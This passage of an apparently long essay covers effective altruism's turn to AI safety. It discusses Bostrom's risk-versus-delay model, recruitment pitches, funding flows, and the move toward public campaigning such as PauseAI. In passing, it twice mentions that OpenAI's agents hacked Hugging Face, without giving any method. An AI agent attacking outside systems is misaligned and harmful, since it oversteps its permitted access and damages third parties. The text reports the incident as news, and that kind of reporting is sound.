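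(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. A year's delay gives the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. When the risk from AI is low, that reduces life expectancy by about 34 years, while one percentage point of AI risk reduces it by 14. On these assumptions, removing one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about five months, compared with 10 million years for the longtermist.

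Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk by a steady fraction each year and calculates how long to wait.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into military programmes or by becoming a permanent ban.

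This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If people discounted later years of life at 3% a year, the limit would be about 44% on Bostrom's formula, even with the full 1,400 years. Someone old, sick or poor has less to lose and less time to wait, and so should generally want superintelligence sooner than someone young and comfortable.

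The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65, read the paper as an argument for speeding up. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One commenter on the version posted online objected that, besides long lives, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but thought it worth knowing what follows from it.

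Someone who wants AI stopped for decades can still argue solely from the interests of people alive today, but only by claiming that the risk is extremely high, that the promised cures are unlikely, or that people care about much besides their own survival. Yudkowsky argues that the risk is extremely high. In Bostrom's model, never launching is also the best choice if the starting risk is 99% and there is no progress on safety. At moderate risks, the model gives little support for a long pause. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

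### Survivors, jobs and art

Parfit argued that a war that kills everyone would be much worse than one that kills 99% of people. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, it would cause 82 million more deaths, or about 1% more. Nanda sees the difference but doesn't care much about it, because the collapse of civilisation seems to him bad enough to spend a career preventing.

Counting only people now alive, rather than future generations too, affects what to fund. A refuge that kept 10,000 people alive through a disaster would be valued for saving those 10,000 lives, not humanity's whole future. Pandemics also become a higher priority relative to AI. Nanda finds it easier to see how AI could kill everyone than how a virus could, but for people now alive, a virus that killed 99% of them would be nearly as bad as extinction.

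Alexander gives a case in which the two views lead to different answers. Suppose you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist strongly prefers to prevent the war. He doubts that such choices come up much in practice.

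His method can be applied to work and culture too. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a livelihood is 1% as bad as dying. Saving the 820,000 lives in the earlier example would then be worth as much as saving 82 million livelihoods. That is a large number, but a law protecting people's work across many countries could plausibly save a comparable number at low cost. On the common-sense view, artists' losses count directly, and so does whatever the public loses when there is less human art.

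Bostrom notes that laws making it harder to lay off workers would probably slow AI down a little. A longtermist worried about extinction might welcome the delay. Someone who hopes that AI will cure their parents' illnesses might see it as a drawback, even if they sympathise with the workers.

### Recruiting for 2027

80,000 Hours now tells potential recruits that their own lives are at risk. In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, Rodriguez addresses people who are scared and think superintelligence may be only a year or two away. She used to answer "maybe" when such people asked whether to change careers, but she now asks them to make a plan within a week and apply for several jobs before Christmas, "because our lives depend on it". She warns that AI companies could reach a point of no return within 12–18 months, with systems that are smarter than people in every way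 and that nobody can control or switch off.

Rodriguez also appeals to people who save children from malaria or campaign against factory farming. She says it is painful to ask them to stop, and tells them they can return to that work if humanity gets through this. She borrows an argument about urgency from Claire Zabel, who leads work on short timelines at Coefficient Giving. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. Zabel's argument is that if only a year is left and changing jobs takes three months, a recruit has nine useful months, and waiting one more month wastes over a tenth of them.

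Counting only people alive today, a year in AI safety does more good than a year of health work that saves 100 lives if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 82 million. That reduction is tiny, but nobody can tell whether a particular recruit will achieve it, whereas health researchers can measure the effects of bednets. Many recruits may never get a job in the field. 80,000 Hours' own advisers find that people fairly often drop out once they see how much work the change takes. Rodriguez admits that forecasts are hard and that there may be more time than she fears. If there is, the argument for dropping everything this year is much weaker, and people and animals will have lost the recruits' help because of a mistake.

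### Whether the simpler pitch is candid

Leaving the far future out of a pitch is clearly honest if the speaker would make the same case without it. Nanda would, because he is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, gives living people more weight than distant generations and doesn't really think of himself as a longtermist. Shulman also explained in his interview why strong longtermism doesn't excite him. Rodriguez expects the crisis so soon that fear for her own life is a believable motive. 80,000 Hours has published its longtermist view of scale.

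A commenter on Nanda's post objected that the pitch left out effective altruists with different priorities. Nanda replied that most people who write these pitches are longtermists recruiting for their own priorities. Alexander thought that philosophers motivated by longtermism should say so, but he preferred to talk to everybody else about the danger of dying.

MacAskill, replying under Alexander's post, worried more about what recruits would do later than about honesty. He wanted the movement to promote its goals and not just the means to them. People who give up meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which doesn't help chickens. Similarly, someone who fears AI only for the sake of people alive today may learn how much AI could benefit them, decide that the risk is worth taking and want it sooner. Bostrom's 2026 paper sets out much of that reasoning. MacAskill also feared that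 recruits would drift away if AI progress slowed. He leaned towards promoting longtermism but was happy to try both messages. Nanda conceded that a movement built on his pitch might stop comparing causes and miss the next important one, but he accepted that risk for introductory material.

The omission matters most where the two arguments lead to different policies. Suppose a longtermist asks a 75-year-old to support a fifty-year ban on superintelligence because the technology might kill her. He may sincerely believe this. But the ban could also deprive her of the only cure for old age she could live to see, and he would want it anyway for the sake of people not yet born. She would probably want to know both of these facts before deciding. If he asks her to support independent safety testing, he has much less to disclose, since both arguments favour it.

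## How the argument produced careers, money and organisations

People who decide that AI is the most urgent problem still need useful work to do on it and someone to pay them. Effective altruists built a route from books, blogs and student groups, through career advice, conferences, fellowships and small grants, to jobs in AI companies, research groups, think tanks and government. Few recruits pass through every stage, and each stage suits some kinds of people better than others.

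### From a student group to a job

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, already the biggest funder of AI safety, surveyed about 200 people, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it. According to Eli Rose, who ran the survey, they had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20. Student groups at a few universities had an outsized effect. Respondents gave the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard 40–55% of all the credit they gave to EA groups, though some groups elsewhere were newer and had had less time to recruit.

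These groups may do more to find sympathetic people than to change minds. *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (Koehler, 2025) includes anonymous comments from other organisers. One organiser thought that teaching EA concepts achieves little unless the listener is already "a proto-EA". Another replied that the teaching often strengthens such leanings or makes the ideas more popular.

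Career advice usually comes next. 80,000 Hours, whose website Koehler runs, now concentrates on helping people make AI go well, so someone interested in another cause will find less there than they would have a decade ago. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a survey of the movement's members, found that global poverty got the highest rating overall, but support for longtermist causes was higher among more engaged members. Some people who join because of malaria may come round to AI, while others may lose interest and leave. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

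Conferences put newcomers in touch with employers. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, complains that they feel like job fairs and that people well into their careers need urging to attend. Newcomers therefore learn more slowly than they could from those who know the field best. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person.)

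Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that AI safety began without degree courses or recognised credentials, so funders had to create their own training. One fellowship, SERI MATS, pairs candidates with experienced mentors for six months. Funders also backed people who had few of the usual signs of credibility. This opened the field to self-taught people, but it still favoured those who could afford six months away from an ordinary job.

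Small grants pay for retraining or a first independent project. The Long-Term Future Fund specialises in them. Its median AI safety grant is $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an analysis of grant records last updated in January 2025. A $25,000 grant covers some months of work, after which the recipient needs another grant or a job.

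The best-paid jobs are at the companies building AI. MacAskill puts starting pay for technical safety researchers at some employers at around $1 million a year, including shares. He says public campaigning pays much less and attracts "a lot more hate". Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied to Koehler that EA's work on AI safety had become "a talent program for Anthropic". She thought young effective altruists were afraid that disagreeing with the companies would make them seem unsophisticated.

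Ben West, another effective altruist, replied that under a quarter of the people on the companies' trust and safety teams usually seemed to be effective altruists, compared with over 80% on the least glamorous safety projects he had worked on. These are one person's impressions, and they don't really answer Elmore's point, because a company could hire many of the movement's most capable people even if effective altruists were a small minority of its staff.

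### How close the movement was to the companies

The movement's ties to AI companies are older than most of its training programmes. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first backer. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two researchers close to effective altruism, attended the dinner where OpenAI took shape, and each later led a safety team there. Amodei then left to start Anthropic, and Christiano left to start the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

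Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. Critics within the movement say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders of the grant say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps a little later, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Both sides are guessing what would have happened without the grant. Campos and Schiff use the dispute to show how hard it is for funders who think in terms of expected impact to agree even on past decisions.

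### What people say drew them in

In the 2020 EA Survey, 1,912 people (88% of participants) answered a question about where they had first heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities found that 16% had first heard of it from someone they knew and 13% from 80,000 Hours. Just over half (50.7%) said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved.

Open Philanthropy surveyed fewer people in more detail. It invited those whom its staff and advisers expected to do the most good over their careers, and up to 217 answered each question. It asked them what had most increased the good they expected to do, and listed 34 organisations, writings, groups and discussion sites connected with effective altruism. Organisations received 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and groups and discussion sites 10–20%. On those figures, the four elite university groups account for at most 11% of the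 credit.

The results change when respondents can also credit individuals they talked to. On the single question that allowed this, organisations got about 40% of the credit, individuals 30%, writings 15%, and groups and discussion sites 10%. A few people who gave advice or made introductions had as much effect as whole organisations. The writings of Singer, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also did well on several measures, as did 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel had thought it plausible that a handful of efforts would be over a hundred times as influential as the rest, but the differences were much smaller.

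Both surveys reached people through the movement, so they can't measure how many others it put off. Rose says his data are mostly about success stories. A student group that recruited ten people would look equally successful whether it repelled nobody or a hundred others. Respondents were also looking back on their own decisions, and may credit an organisation for one they would have made anyway. Most of the influences they described date from about 2015 to 2018, years before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation.

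These results also do not show which argument persuaded people. Someone who credits 80,000 Hours may have been persuaded by the number of people who could live in the future, or by fear for her own children.

### Who paid for it

AI safety was a tiny field for most of the 2010s. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, the field's first large donation from outside its original circle. Open Philanthropy began a programme on AI risk the following year under Holden Karnofsky, with money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million, according to Campos and Schiff. It was by far the largest funder, though AI safety accounted for only about 12% of its giving.

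Two other large sources of money gave the field some independence from Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has funded most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which had given AI safety projects about $53 million since 2019 at the latest count in the *Overview*. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, twice what Open Philanthropy had ever spent on AI safety. The institute therefore had little need for outside grants when it called for a pause in AI training two years later.

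The table combines estimates from the *Overview* with figures from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). (Coefficient Giving is Open Philanthropy's new name.)

| Year | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | The whole field |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists |
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants |
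| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient's grants for technical safety, security and building the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | The same |

The jump between 2023 and 2024 is partly due to a change in what the figures include. The sixfold rise since 2024 can't be explained that way, because Coefficient counts the same kinds of grant in all three years.

### What the FTX collapse changed

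For a few months in 2022 the field had another major donor, the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched in February. The *Overview* estimates that by August the fund had promised about $32 million to AI safety projects. At that pace it would have given more in a year than Open Philanthropy did in 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and the fund closed. Many recipients then had to return money they had received after 11 August.

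The field as a whole recovered financially. The SFF gave about $30 million in 2023, nearly as much as the Future Fund had promised, and Coefficient's later growth far exceeds anything FTX had given. Effective altruism's reputation has been slower to recover, because its most famous donor, Bankman-Fried, went to prison. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna, whose fortune still pays for much of the movement's work, told Forbes she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

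MacAskill thinks the movement's leaders responded badly to FTX's collapse by asking what would be good for EA's brand instead of which ideas were true and important. He doesn't blame them for decisions made in the first months, but writes that the focus on brand persisted, made online discussion less lively and convinced more people that effective altruism was finished.

FTX was only one of several blows. MacAskill also mentions that the left was hostile to the movement's billionaires, the right to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, and the technology industry to the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. AI safety recruiters had begun to play down the EA label before FTX collapsed. In June 2022 Zabel advised them to talk more about existential risk and less about effective altruism and longtermism. MacAskill thinks this may have been good advice then, but that recruiters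 have since gone too far in that direction because of FTX and the AI boom.

### A billion dollars a year

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It says it is moving quickly because its staff think AI that transforms the world may arrive within a few years, and because they expect a wave of new donors and want to build organisations that can use the money well. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Most of its grants of over $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

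Grant decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after his first conversation with Coefficient, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, reports that the institute hopes to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January and up to 100 by September 2027.

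In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a search for people to found new AI safety organisations. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build the organisation, with more for exceptional teams. *About Project Tailwind* points out that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing similar until recently. The project opens the field to experienced founders, whereas the old route suited students willing to train for years. Coefficient says many of the people it has in mind now work for AI companies.

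Funders have faced different shortages at different times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped the SFF choose its grants, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) struggling to find worthy applicants in 2021. By 2025 many good projects were outgrowing what the fund could give. Coefficient is now mainly short of staff, and its grantmakers sometimes encourage groups to ask for more money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its recruitment posts, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into the field within several years but depend on very few advisers. Coefficient has good reason to stress this shortage when recruiting, but its own rapid growth makes the claim believable.

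The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders. Its figures are often best guesses, and it may count some money twice when one fund gives to another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
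| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Four smaller funders | $16 million | $50 million |

Coefficient's share of these sums falls from 74% to 56%, so the field depends on it somewhat less than before. The SFF gave almost two-thirds as much as Open Philanthropy in 2023 and is now a minor funder, although its giving has not fallen much. The list excludes governments, which still contribute little by comparison. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has raised £27 million for alignment research with partners including Anthropic and Amazon.

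### How funders judge success

Nobody can measure how much a grant has lowered the risk of extinction, so funders have to rely on indirect signs of progress. According to Campos and Schiff, the signs funders trust depend on what they already believe about AI. Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of the field's central programmes because its leaders could not tell whether the programme had done more good than harm. They worried that it had given people opportunities to speed up AI.

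The field also grew largely outside the usual academic checks. Its members published much of their research on their own forums, without formal peer review, and some critics call its culture a "near-monoculture". Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. A sample of ten papers, read by one person, is far too small to measure the problem, but even allowing for his margin of error, at most 28% of papers would have such checks. The field needs these checks more now that it moves a billion dollars a year on quick decisions than it did when it spent $9 million.

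### Money made from AI

Much of the new money comes from the AI companies that the movement worries about. Tallinn led early investment rounds in both DeepMind and Anthropic. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026) describes him as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and enjoys the irony that the company's profits may pay for work against the dangers of AI. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021. He and Tuna moved that stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. They no longer gain personally from the stake, but the amount they can give away still depends on Anthropic's value.

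Far larger sums may follow. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers every cause and assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen (2026) in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

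Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value them. Her example is Redwood Research, a non-profit whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Coefficient's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got a 10% estimate of the chance of this from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter much less then, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

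The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, because a donor whose wealth comes from AI shares loses money if campaigners slow the industry down. Yet Tallinn wants speed limits on training, committees with a veto over new models and a global off switch, which could all reduce the value of his own holdings. He shows that such donors can fund strict measures, but he has cared about extinction for many years. Employees who became rich when their company listed its shares may be more reluctant.

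### A legacy movement?

By October 2025, when MacAskill published his memo, AI safety had its own institutions, and AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campuses. He describes two common reactions. Some people regard effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that helped them see the importance of AI early and can now fade away. Others want it to return to global health, animal welfare and giving.

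MacAskill proposes a third course, in which effective altruists keep their existing causes but also take on neglected questions about a world with advanced AI, such as whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, how to stop someone using AI to seize power, and who should govern space. He argues that technical safety already has training programmes and high salaries, while these subjects have almost none. He would also like EA groups to survive on campuses. A typical member is 20 and needs about three years to contribute to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would start in 2028, perhaps too late to help if AI advances quickly. He concedes that AI safety groups are benefiting from a surge of interest that EA groups would miss, and his best guess is that universities should have both.

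The plan has little appeal for anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because to them preventing it is nearly all that matters. MacAskill admits this, though he says some people who worry much more about a takeover than he does still agree with him to varying degrees.

Koehler had made a related case two weeks earlier. She thinks AI safety's professional networks are good at getting sensible measures adopted but tend to avoid large moral questions, many of which AI will raise. She also thinks a movement that openly aims to do good can help its members resist the influence of money and fashion. Rose, who funds both AI safety and EA groups, agreed. He said that effective altruism had seemed necessary in 2020 just to get people thinking about AI risks. That was no longer the case, but he thought effective altruists were still better at starting new lines of safety research. Koehler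 and Rose both work for organisations with a stake in this debate.

Nick, the first person to reply to MacAskill's memo, objected that MacAskill was judging the movement by its ideas when he should look at its results. Nick pointed out that GiveWell had just raised $310 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy, its highest total yet, and that charities started by effective altruists were winning support outside the movement. MacAskill welcomed these successes but said that movements often get stuck on old priorities, as when environmentalists oppose nuclear power. Another commenter thought effective altruism was broken, perhaps beyond repair, and wanted a broader movement with less intellectualism, more organising and clear ways to hold leaders to account. This commenter was already spending more and more time helping a humanist society.

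## From private influence to public campaigning

The founders of AI safety spent years avoiding the kind of organising this commenter wanted. They worked through research, jobs inside AI companies and private talks with officials, and saw little need to involve anyone else. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (normies are people outside the subculture) traces this to a belief that a small group of very clever people could save the world with enough money and computing power. But the founders also had serious reasons for keeping quiet.

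### The case against going public

Some feared that publicity would start a race, because warning people about superintelligence also means convincing them that it is possible and enormously powerful, and some of them will then want to own it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014, brought the warning from blogs to a wider audience and, according to Transformer, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Yet private persuasion had similar effects, since Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first backer.

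Others expected a mobilised public to demand the wrong laws. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2025 that a mass movement would confuse the debate with "untractable or misguided proposals", as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports. The American elections of November 2026 lend this some support. In the completed counts, local voters backed new restrictions or rejected new building on 44 of 45 questions about data centres. The Center for AI Safety, in its newsletter *AISN #85*, points out that companies can move a blocked project to another state or country, and can also improve their models without new data centres. The campaigns had mostly been about noise, the environment and electricity bills, and did little to prevent a catastrophe, though they may have been right about all three issues.

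Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, also worried about party politics. He told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in America and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". If one party adopts the cause and the other opposes it, the next government may undo what the last one did, and a treaty would have to survive many changes of government. The officials newly elected in November who favour a pause in AI development tend to come from the progressive wing, according to the Center for AI Safety.

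Campaigners who attack AI companies also risk losing access to them. A safety researcher inside a company can argue for more testing or a later launch, but only while its leaders are willing to listen. In *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety says researchers and organisations hold back from criticising Anthropic because they fear losing funding or career opportunities. The newsletter exaggerates when it calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the field's sole funder, since Coefficient Giving is still the largest. But the fear is plausible, because many people in the field hope to work for the company or have friends there.

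### What private influence won and lost

Private influence did get results. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required some transparency from AI developers. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which recruited technical staff from leading companies to test their models, and other governments copied it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, included rules on transparency and red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system and find its faults) that AI safety advocates had pushed for from inside regulatory bodies. Safety researchers at the companies also won significant computing power for alignment work.

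Much of this did not last. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not delay the rules for testing the most powerful models. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence, then dissolved the team within a year. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported.

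Most of the losses were promises or orders that one person or company could withdraw. Some gains have survived or are new. Rodriguez includes a Californian law that requires the biggest AI companies to report publicly on how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and the decision by Anthropic and OpenAI to let independent evaluators in. The companies' decision is another voluntary commitment.

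The opposition had also grown. In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with over $100 million in promised funding, to support candidates who favour the industry. Safety advocates now had to expect that officials would hear from the industry too. De Simone drew a lesson from his years in climate campaigning, where oil companies had lied about the effects of fossil fuels. He thought some safety advocates still sorted AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" even though all of them were in the same race.

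### How slowing down became respectable

In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace of the forecasting group AI Impacts published an essay, "Let's think about slowing down AI". She was puzzled that people who expected AI to kill everyone tried to make it safe, or to help responsible people build it first, but hardly considered delaying it. The usual reply was that nobody could stop such a valuable technology. Grace answered that societies often hold back technologies that look useful or profitable, such as human cloning and geoengineering.

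She also questioned whether countries or companies had to race. In an ordinary arms race, each side is safer if it stays ahead. But if hastily built AI kills everyone, including the people who built it, winning is worthless and each side has a selfish reason to slow down. This argument works well for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely, but someone who puts the risk at 5% and fears a rival's victory more may still prefer to race. Campaigners therefore first have to persuade governments that the danger is high.

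Three months later, in an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced an AI company of his own that July. But the letter brought front-page coverage around the world to a demand that many insiders had thought too extreme to mention.

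In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it proposed no policy, people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. Signing required no concessions from them, but campaigners who had been dismissed as cranks could now quote the companies' own leaders.

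By 2024 some insiders were openly criticising the field's habits. According to Transformer, a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what mistakes the AI safety community was making. Their main complaints were that it relied too much on theoretical arguments and was too insular. A couple of them blamed effective altruists for dismissing public outreach in favour of technical work. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, said that an outsider would find it hard to trust a group whose stated motives tend to lead to the same results as "deliberate power-seeking". Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI models can do, suggested imagining that people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. The survey was too small to represent the whole field, and criticising insularity is not the same as supporting public protest, but these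 critics had themselves benefited from the field's reliance on private influence.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, were the most striking converts to public campaigning. Transformer reports that they and their circle had for decades treated persuading the public as a distraction. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that he expected building a too-powerful AI under present conditions to kill everyone on Earth. By then he had lost hope that researchers would solve the alignment problem in time. That left governments to stop a rich industry, and they would need voters' support to do it. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and Soares toured to promote it. In February 2026 they hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

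Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, credits the book with persuading another lawmaker, Representative Greg Casar, that AI might cause extinction. In the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a public warning, Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress. About six came, asking how much time was left and what they should do. The book's contribution is hard to judge, because the hack and the resignation would have alarmed them anyway.

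### PauseAI's case for a movement

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat server. Volunteers joined weekly calls, handed out flyers and wrote to politicians, and some started groups in their own countries. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that PauseAI has since built a presence in more than 15 countries for under $600,000. Coefficient Giving expects to spend that much on AI safety about every five hours in 2026. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and the post is an appeal for funds, so the figures for PauseAI are the group's own and present its best case.

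Da Rui and Fournes begin their argument with a hypothetical member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI, believes most of it and does nothing. To act, she would have to oppose an industry that her own government is courting, and no voter has ever written to her about extinction. A better briefing wouldn't help, but if hundreds of constituents had written to her first, she could act on the same briefing without risking her career. Da Rui and Fournes say they encountered this problem in Brussels in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support.

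They want a binding international treaty that pauses the development of advanced general-purpose AI, and list five things it would need:

1. public demand strong enough to reward the leaders who sign
2. agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is responsible
3. political will in several major powers
4. a technical plan for carrying it out
5. people ready to turn a crisis into political action

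PauseAI works on the first, third and fifth, and leaves the rest mainly to scientists and policy groups. Its leaders don't mind if constituents' letters are clumsy, because experts make the argument and the letters show that voters care enough to remember the issue at an election.

PauseAI expects to grow mainly through people who already know each other. Da Rui and Fournes cite a study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went differed from those who withdrew more in their friendships with other participants and their experience of organising than in the strength of their convictions. PauseAI therefore trains volunteers who train others. Local groups run their own affairs, but the central organisation can stop them using its name if they depart from its message.

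One MEP's request for public support is weak evidence, especially since such a request can also be a polite refusal. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries agreed earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a mass movement. They reply that the financial incentives and rivalry behind AI are much stronger, which is true but also makes a movement's task harder. They hope to reach critical mass in two to three years. British campaigners against the slave trade, whom the leader of PauseAI's British branch takes as a model, took 20 years to get it banned.

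The movement also has gaps in the places where a treaty would most need its support. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia when da Rui and Fournes wrote. In the United States, the campaigning under its name is done by PauseAI US, a separate organisation founded by Holly Elmore. In September 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported that the two groups had recently "split acrimoniously". Alexander's account is hardly neutral, since he sides with the global group and calls the Americans "hostile and annoying". He advised American readers either to ask the global group about its plans to expand into the United States or to join PauseAI US and put up with its faults.

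PauseAI was also short of money. Da Rui and Fournes said it could cover its costs only until October 2026. A reader of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* on the EA Forum asked whether the volunteers running local groups had been told, since they would want to know whether the central organisation would still exist in six months.

### Fasts, marches and an attack

Elmore once said that PauseAI US's protests were often tiny because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India, targeting AI companies instead of governments. Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. After attending a small, brief PauseAI protest, he had decided that protesters can put pressure on a company only by coming back every day and "actually being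 annoying".

In February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, in what PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest up to that time. In March, Trazzi organised a march in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race, where Soares and Elmore spoke. Transformer reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office, mostly men and nearly all white, with signs that outsiders would have struggled to understand. The march made the cautious demand that company leaders commit to pausing if everyone else did. That condition is sensible for anyone worried about a race, but it will draw few people to a protest.

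In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI forbids its members to break any law, while other activists see peaceful arrests as a legitimate way to get attention.

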